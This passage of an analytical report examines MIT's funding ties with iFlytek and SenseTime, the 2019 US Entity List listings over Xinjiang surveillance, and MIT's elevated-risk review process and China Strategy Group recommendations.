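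CSAIL told Harney that it had considered the concerns and decided to continue, because the researchers could publish all the results and did not expect the work to have immediate applications. Publication prevents a sponsor from having exclusive access to the research, but the sponsor can still use it, and iFlytek could have read the papers without paying for them.

The main benefits of the agreement for iFlytek may have been contact with leading researchers and a better reputation. The company showed some interest in its reputation when its 2018 annual report promoted a "strategic cooperation" with Princeton, which the university said was only a gift to support one professor's basic research. CSAIL's defence addresses how the research might be used, but not whether a famous laboratory should lend its name to a supplier of police surveillance.

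### The evidence about SenseTime

The case against SenseTime rests largely on two joint ventures. SenseTime owned 49 percent of one, SenseNets, and sold its stake "out of business considerations" a few months after MIT announced the alliance. Victor Gevers, a Dutch hacker who looks for privacy breaches, later found that SenseNets had left a database open on the internet for months. The database held personal information, including location and ethnicity, on more than 2.6 million people in Xinjiang, 28 percent of whom were Uyghurs.

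SenseTime also left the other venture, Tangli Technology, which Hawkins says provided data analysis and surveillance for police in Xinjiang. Fortune (2021) instead reported that SenseTime sold a 51 percent stake in Leon Technology, a surveillance firm based in Xinjiang, six months before the American sanctions of October 2019. The China Project's *SenseTime postpones Hong Kong IPO after more U.S. sanctions* (2021) mentions only a security joint venture in Xinjiang. These accounts may all describe one sale, but they disagree about what SenseTime owned. In December 2021 the U.S. Treasury Department (2021) named Leon among eight Chinese companies in an announcement about surveillance of ethnic and religious minorities.

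SenseTime denied the accusations, telling Hawkins that its technology had "never been applied for any unethical practices" and that it did no business with security forces in Xinjiang. But its chief executive, Xu Li, had told Bloomberg News in September 2019 that police used the company's technology after buying it through third parties. If SenseTime sold through intermediaries, it could truthfully deny dealing with Xinjiang's police and still not know everything they did with its software. The denial is also hard to reconcile with its former stake in a company that served those police, unless that company used none of SenseTime's technology.

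### What the Entity List restricts

On 9 October 2019 the US Commerce Department added SenseTime and iFlytek to the Entity List, along with six other companies and 20 police bodies in Xinjiang. The police in Kashgar, named as iFlytek's customer in the 2016 notice, were among them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) justified the listing on human rights grounds, stating that all 28 organisations had been "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in China's campaign against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It gave this reason for the whole group and did not set out evidence against each company. The legal standard, "reasonable cause to believe" based on specific facts, is much lower than a criminal court's. The decision shows what the American government had concluded, but it adds little to the published evidence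 about either company.

Some people in China saw the listing as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, since it came during a trade war. *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition*, by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the decision was "about Xinjiang first and foremost", but agreed that it also suited the administration's wider aims in AI.

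The Entity List controls exports. Anyone sending a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needs a licence, and for most items the government's default is to refuse one. As CSIS explained, a listing does not automatically stop American companies from doing business with the organisation. Bloomberg's *Chinese AI Project Is Under Review at MIT After U.S. Blacklists* (2019) therefore overstated the restriction when it reported that American organisations could not have commercial relationships with listed companies.

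Americans could still invest in SenseTime after the listing, and Fidelity and Qualcomm remained among its investors in 2020. Bloomberg also reported that MIT itself had invested in Megvii, another of the listed companies. A university could also keep accepting money and publishing papers, because American export rules generally do not cover published research, but it would need a licence to send iFlytek restricted equipment or proprietary software.

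The new Entity List restrictions made research with a listed company riskier, even where it was legal. The law firm Hogan Lovells warned in *BIS targets alleged human rights violations by expanding Entity List* (2019) that universities as well as companies needed to consider the restrictions carefully. A project that began as open research could later fall under the rules if the sponsor wanted a working prototype or unpublished software.

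### How the iFlytek agreement ended

MIT responded to the listing by saying it would review its relationships with all the newly listed organisations and "modify any interactions, as necessary". NBC Boston reported that the review included SenseTime and iFlytek. SenseTime said it was "deeply disappointed" by the American decision and that people had misunderstood the company.

MIT ended the iFlytek agreement in February 2020, four months after the listing and with more than three years left to run. The news came out in April in WIRED's *MIT Cuts Ties With a Chinese AI Firm Amid Human Rights Concerns*, which reported that MIT had acted after examining an upcoming project. According to The Washington Times (2020), summarising WIRED's report, MIT had used its tighter guidelines for Chinese funding, and some students and staff had opposed the relationship.

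MIT did not give a reason for its decision. Maria Zuber, its vice president for research, told WIRED that MIT took "very seriously" concerns about national security, economic security and human rights, but she did not say which of them had applied to iFlytek. The extra review that MIT had introduced for Chinese projects in 2019 covered all three (MIT, 2021).

Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology chief, thanked MIT for "standing up for American values" and urged other institutions to cut ties with listed Chinese companies that violated human rights. His comments show how the government wanted people to understand the decision, but he was not speaking for MIT.

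Human rights may well have been the main reason, given the reporting on Xinjiang and the grounds for the listing. But the White House had also accused iFlytek in 2018 of supporting China's military modernisation, which would have been a national security concern, and the upcoming project may also have had its own problems. Accounts that give human rights as the reason MIT left go beyond what MIT has said. Rutgers Business School had ended its own five-year agreement with iFlytek a year earlier, by mutual consent, and did not give a reason either.

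### What became of the SenseTime alliance

MIT does not seem to have announced an end to the SenseTime alliance. In May 2020 it told Hawkins that it would not return the company's donations. MIT faced the question again in December 2021, when the Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, which then postponed a $767 million share sale in Hong Kong. The Treasury said it acted because SenseTime had developed face recognition programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, "with a particular focus on identifying ethnic Uyghurs". It cited patent applications in which a SenseTime subsidiary had highlighted its ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks.

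MIT reviewed the gift after those sanctions and again decided to keep it. The clearest account of what happened to the money comes from Kimberly Allen, MIT's director of media relations, more than five years after the alliance began. She told The College Fix, for its article *MIT keeps donation from company that helps surveil Uyghurs in China*, that any unallocated money was on hold. MIT had stopped asking researchers for proposals that the gift might fund and was not going ahead with any fellowships.

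Allen also said that MIT had no sponsored research collaborations with SenseTime. The College Fix thought this seemed to contradict MIT's enthusiastic statement in 2018 that SenseTime had "jointly created" the alliance. Both statements can be true, because MIT paid for the 27 projects from a gift, not under a research contract. But MIT had presented the gift as a partnership when that looked good, and emphasised the legal difference only after SenseTime had become an embarrassment.

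So the alliance had in practice stopped funding new work by the time of Allen's statement. MIT did not say how much money was left, or whether SenseTime had paid the rest of its pledge after 2019. Tang died in December 2023 (Fortune, 2023), and MIT does not appear to have said since then what it will do with the remaining money.

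## How MIT reviews partners from China

When MIT accepted money from SenseTime and iFlytek in 2018, it had no special procedure for Chinese partners. It did have an International Advisory Committee, which Reif had set up in 2007, while he was provost. Reif explained in *MIT and Saudi engagement* (2019) that some of MIT's engineers had wanted to work with a Saudi university on solar power and desalination, and that MIT had no formal way to review foreign projects at the time.

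The committee became less effective over the next decade, according to Richard Lester, who oversaw MIT's international activities from 2015 to 2024. MIT rebuilt it in 2017 as a permanent committee led by faculty. In 2018 new projects in China raised harder questions about security and human rights. Reif ordered a review of MIT's Saudi ties after the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi that October. Lester wrote in a 2020 article for MIT's faculty newsletter that a stricter process had begun in January 2019. MIT announced it in April 2019 as a review of "elevated-risk" projects, meaning those involving China (including Hong Kong), Russia or Saudi Arabia.

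### How a project goes through the review

A project needs the review if its money comes from one of the three countries, or if MIT people will work or a partner is based in one of them. MIT's *Elevated-risk project review process* applies only to formal agreements, so a professor can exchange ideas with a colleague in Beijing without asking permission. MIT sometimes also reviews projects from other countries, such as those with foreign defence agencies.

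The International Coordinating Committee reviews every project first. Its members are staff who specialise in finance, law, tax, export control and operations. They look into the sponsor, sometimes with help from outside firms, and suggest ways to reduce the risks. The project's lead researcher decides whether to make the changes. The committee then advises the vice provost for international activities either to let the project go ahead or, if significant risks remain, to send it to the Senior Risk Group.

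The faculty's International Advisory Committee reviews only a few projects, which the vice provost selects after consulting its chair. The committee considers whether they would advance MIT's education, research and service, and sends its recommendation to the Senior Risk Group, made up of the vice provost, the vice president for research and the general counsel. That group decides whether to reject a project or approve it with a plan for managing the risks.

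The president and provost appear on MIT's 2024 chart *Elevated-risk review process*, but the written procedure does not specify which cases reach them or whether they can overrule the group.

A separate Gift Acceptance Committee examines gifts and refers those from the three countries for elevated-risk review. The committee grew out of two faculty-led inquiries that MIT began in 2019, after controversies over Saudi money and donations from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Peter Fisher and Tavneet Suri, who led the inquiries, described the resulting proposals in the MIT Faculty Newsletter (2020). A gift that failed a "red light" test, on matters such as the law, national security or human rights, would not proceed unless someone appealed. A committee of 18, half of them faculty, would discuss "yellow light" problems, such as a threat to MIT's reputation.

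MIT's *Risk Categories for Elevated Risk Reviews* lists what reviewers should consider:

- whether someone could use the research against the United States, or a partner could gain access to other sensitive MIT technology
- whether the results could help a government violate human rights, or the project could make such a government look more respectable
- whether a foreign company would gain on its American rivals, for example by using unpublished know-how from federally funded research
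- whether the project could lead to discrimination on campus, give outsiders undue influence over research or use biometric or genetic data that people had not properly agreed to share
- whether MIT would comply with export controls, keep control of its intellectual property, have access to the data and be free to publish
- whether the partner is who it claims to be, where its money comes from and whether MIT could end the agreement if necessary.

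Reviewers also have to ask what MIT would lose by refusing. MIT does not publish a formula for weighing that loss against the risks, so two projects with similar risks could receive different decisions if one promised greater benefits.

The review process has changed little since April 2019. Of its three committees, only the Senior Risk Group was new at the time. Maria Zuber, then vice president for research, told MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, that the process covered large agreements involving several researchers but not smaller projects (*MIT instates new review process for ‘elevated-risk’ international proposals*). But most of the projects reviewed in the first year involved only one or two principal investigators. The current rules don't exempt small projects, and they specify how gifts enter the review and what to do about informal work.

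MIT proposed 154 projects involving the three countries in that first year, most of them with China or Hong Kong. The staff committee referred 28 to the Senior Risk Group, which approved 16, declined nine and had yet to decide on three. The group rejected more than a third of the cases it decided, but only about 6 percent of all proposals. The faculty committee looked at just three projects. MIT does not seem to have published figures for any later year, so it is hard to tell whether the review has become stricter.

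### Huawei, ZTE and Saudi Aramco

When MIT announced the review, it also announced its first decision, which was to accept no new engagements with the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE and not to renew existing ones. In their letter, Lester and Zuber cited "federal investigations regarding violations of sanction restrictions". American prosecutors had accused Huawei of violating sanctions on Iran, which the company denied, and ZTE had already paid $1.4 billion in penalties over Iran and North Korea.

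The practical effect was small. MIT had fewer than five engagements with Huawei, which it let run until they expired, and none with ZTE. Zuber said MIT would reconsider if Huawei resolved matters with the American government. Huawei told CNN Business it was disappointed but understood "the pressure they're under". Zuber said nobody in government had threatened MIT's funding, though she also described the new process as a proactive response to federal concerns.

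Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was a much harder case. It was a founding member of the MIT Energy Initiative and had paid MIT about $5 million a year, according to Lester (2019). Its membership expired in late 2018, during Reif's review of Saudi ties. In February 2019 Reif decided that existing Saudi projects could continue if the faculty involved wanted them to, but that renewals would have to go through the stricter process.

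The faculty committee considered Aramco throughout that spring and recommended a moratorium in June. The Senior Risk Group agreed in July and extended the moratorium the following February, to wait for Suri's committee to finish its work on principles. On 3 September 2020, a week before that committee released its report, Lester and Zuber announced in *Decision regarding collaboration with Saudi Aramco* (2020) that MIT would not renew Aramco's membership or consider new sponsored work with it "at this time".

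They described the consultations but did not give a reason. Most of the rest of the letter is praise for Aramco as "a valued research partner". The Huawei letter had included a reason but little about how MIT had applied the new process to the two companies. The closest thing to an explanation for Aramco came after Reif had left office, when he said in *Remarks During the Penn Global 10th Anniversary Conference* (2023) that MIT had not renewed engagements "deemed too close to the Saudi regime". He did not name Aramco.

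Lester had already conceded that the process "surely failed" in one respect, because MIT would take almost two years to decide, while most other cases took four to six weeks or less. The delay gave faculty time to be heard, but few companies or researchers could plan around such a long wait. Money doesn't explain the delay well, since ending all of MIT's revenue from Saudi universities and government-linked organisations would have cut its annual budget by only about 0.2 percent.

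### What Reif said about ties with China

Reif created the first advisory committee and supported a stronger review, but most of his public remarks about China defended people and academic exchange. In June 2019, less than three months after MIT announced the new process, he wrote a letter to the university opposing suspicion of Chinese academics. *University Engagement with China* (Lester, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) quotes his remark that MIT had flourished as "a magnet for the world's finest talent".

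The two positions are compatible because the review examines agreements, not a researcher's ancestry. But researchers from China are more likely than others to have research partners there, so even a fair process could give them more paperwork and more reason to worry.

That worry became much more serious in January 2021, when federal authorities arrested Gang Chen, an MIT mechanical engineer who studies heat transfer. The government's complaint referred to MIT's work with the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen. In his *Letter to the community re. SUSTECH Relationship and Professor Chen* (2021), Reif declined to discuss the charges, but explained that the partnership belonged to Chen's department rather than to Chen personally, and that it had MIT's support.

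In 2018, SUSTech agreed to pay MIT $25 million over five years. Of this, $19 million was for joint research and education, and $6 million was a gift for building renovations and a graduate fellowship. MIT had received about half the total by the time of the arrest. In his letter, Reif made an important correction by showing that the money supported a group of researchers. He did not say whether MIT had since put the agreement through the elevated-risk review, which did not exist when the agreement was made.

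Prosecutors dropped all the charges in January 2022. Chen said afterwards that the scientific community was "terrified". In his 2023 speech, Reif said that Chen and others whom the government had wrongly accused had become more cautious about their research, their collaborators and whether to seek federal money. Speaking about China, he said that sometimes "the government from which we must protect our faculty is our own".

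In the same speech, Reif accepted limits, saying that universities cannot support work that could help other countries use advanced technology against the United States or their own citizens. He also wanted MIT to ask, "What do we risk by not engaging?" He answered that America would understand less about other countries' technology and what their people want. He noted that, by one measure, China now produced more highly cited research than the United States, so broad restrictions would slow American science too.

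He returned to the question in a February 2024 essay, *Universities as tools of diplomacy*. It argues that collaboration has great benefits and little risk in fields such as climate change, pandemic prevention, cancer treatment and food safety. It also argues that personal ties between the two countries make an accident, such as a collision between military aircraft, less likely to escalate into war.

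The first argument is strong for the fields he names, but AI is not one of them. Speech and face recognition are harder cases because the same methods can help a doctor or a police force. The second argument supports contact between researchers more than it supports taking money from any particular company.

### The China Strategy Group

In early 2021 Reif asked eight senior faculty and administrators to advise MIT on how to deal with China. Lily Tsai, the chair of the faculty, and Lester led the group, which included Daniela Rus, who had signed the iFlytek agreement. The group released its report for comment in October 2022 and published the final version in November, near the end of Reif's presidency.

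Lester and colleagues recommended "selective engagement", in which MIT would assess the risks of each project instead of cutting ties with the whole country. They thought the United States would lose more than it gained from sweeping restrictions on academic research. They noted that 816 of MIT's graduate students in 2021–22, about 11 percent, came from China, as did 19 percent of its postdocs.

Under the report's principles, MIT should not accept threats to the integrity of its research, including attempts to stop publication, or let a partner exclude people because of their nationality or ethnicity. MIT also should not join research that might help a government use advanced technology against the United States or abuse its own people. A less absolute principle called for caution where MIT's involvement might merely lend respectability to a government's actions. MIT would then weigh the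 danger against the expected benefits.

The advice on companies was more specific. MIT should have no relationship with a company that takes part directly in government intelligence work or supplies the Chinese armed forces with products that have military applications. The same applies to a company if there is credible evidence that its activities or products contribute to the suppression of human rights in Xinjiang or elsewhere in China.

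The iFlytek agreement would have been hard to justify by that last test, given what Human Rights Watch had already reported about the company. The report also said the same guidelines should apply to donors, so MIT could no longer treat a company like SenseTime more leniently because its money came as a gift. The report did not say what MIT should do with gifts it had already received.

For companies that pass, the report suggested asking whether both sides bring expertise, whether the results will be publishable and who else funds the partner. State-owned companies would need a higher level of review but would not be banned. The group was also wary of companies that pay for membership of an MIT programme, since they may get access to researchers and information and offer little in return. Membership of the Chinese Communist Party would not by itself disqualify a donor.

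As well as covering companies, the report advised MIT not to collaborate with China's national defence universities or appoint their current employees as postdocs or visiting researchers. It told faculty to stay out of recruitment programmes designed to transfer technology to China, and to leave their usual phones and laptops at home when they travel there.

MIT has put much of the guidance for individual researchers into practice. In December 2022 it introduced a tool for checking informal collaborations, and in June 2023 it introduced ten points on working internationally, according to MIT's *Vice Provost for International Activities*. In *Mitigating risk in international and outside professional activities*, Zuber and Lester (2024) added a primer on risks such as foreign recruitment programmes and gifts, and a guide to reporting outside work.

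There is less evidence that MIT has adopted the tests for companies as firm rules. The current review procedure includes questions about human rights and national security but does not list the circumstances that, according to the report, should disqualify a company. Reviewers may apply the tests anyway, but people outside MIT can't easily find out.

### Too late, or too strict?

Critics had complained about timing and secrecy before the China report came out. An open letter in The Tech (2019) asked MIT to publish a detailed account of its relationship with each remaining major Saudi sponsor, university or donor, and to explain how it makes ethical decisions about research partnerships and endowment investments. An essay in Fortune (2022), published days after Russia invaded Ukraine, argued that universities should have ended questionable foreign partnerships long before. A co-author had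 sent written questions to Reif and Lester about MIT's Russian ties.

MIT began working in 2011 with Skoltech, a university it helped to build near Moscow, and ended its role within a day of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. MIT's review process had put Russia on the elevated-risk list three years earlier, but MIT was not willing to leave until the war.

The process also has an independence problem. Lester designed it, chaired the Senior Risk Group and then co-chaired the group that reported on MIT's China policy, according to MIT's *Richard K. Lester*. His experience was clearly useful, but he was partly judging his own work. One commenter on the draft report suggested periodically testing how well the process works. Another wanted every foreign project to have a critic from the same department but outside the project, with the criticism and the response kept on file.

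Other comments show how hard it would be to draw a line that satisfied everyone. One person was certain that Chinese AI and communications companies were helping their government violate people's rights, and said that barring only "direct" links was too lenient. Another pointed out that Ford, General Electric, Amazon and Microsoft all sell to the American military, and asked whether MIT would bar their Chinese equivalents. This person preferred to judge a collaboration by whether it would itself contribute to a military programme.

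That test is sensible for military research but works less well for surveillance. If MIT judged only the project, it could accept a company like iFlytek, but judging the company requires information that is often difficult to get in China.

Two students asked why MIT would refuse to work with Chinese military and intelligence services but not with American or Israeli ones. Another compared the advice on defence universities to Donald Trump's travel ban, arguing that many researchers at those universities do fundamental work with no military links. The group replied, in part, that MIT serves the United States as well as the world, and it has run a defence laboratory for the federal government since 1951. This explains why MIT treats the American military differently, though it won't persuade someone who thinks MIT should refuse all military work.

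The evidence that scrutiny discourages legitimate research is fairly strong, but most of it concerns scrutiny by the federal government. Faculty who had worked well with Chinese colleagues told the strategy group that they were holding back, even from research with little connection to security. One, an American citizen for 20 years, had decided not to apply for federal grants for fear of attracting attention and losing the chance to visit family in China. In a 2021 survey by the American Physical Society, nearly one in five physicists said they had withdrawn from opportunities to collaborate internationally because of research security guidelines.

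MIT's own review probably adds to this. Hong Kong Polytechnic University told the South China Morning Post in 2019 that the new checks might lengthen approvals. Zuber called the effect so far tiny but hard to measure. Figures for approved and rejected projects leave out people who never applied. Zuber also said the process could protect researchers if something went wrong, and a professor with written approval from MIT does have a better answer for an investigator than one who acted alone.

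More disclosure could help with both complaints. Fisher and Suri wanted the gift committee to record its recommendations, including minority opinions, as precedents. If MIT published even anonymous summaries, critics could judge whether it was applying its principles, and researchers could see what kinds of work with China it still approves.
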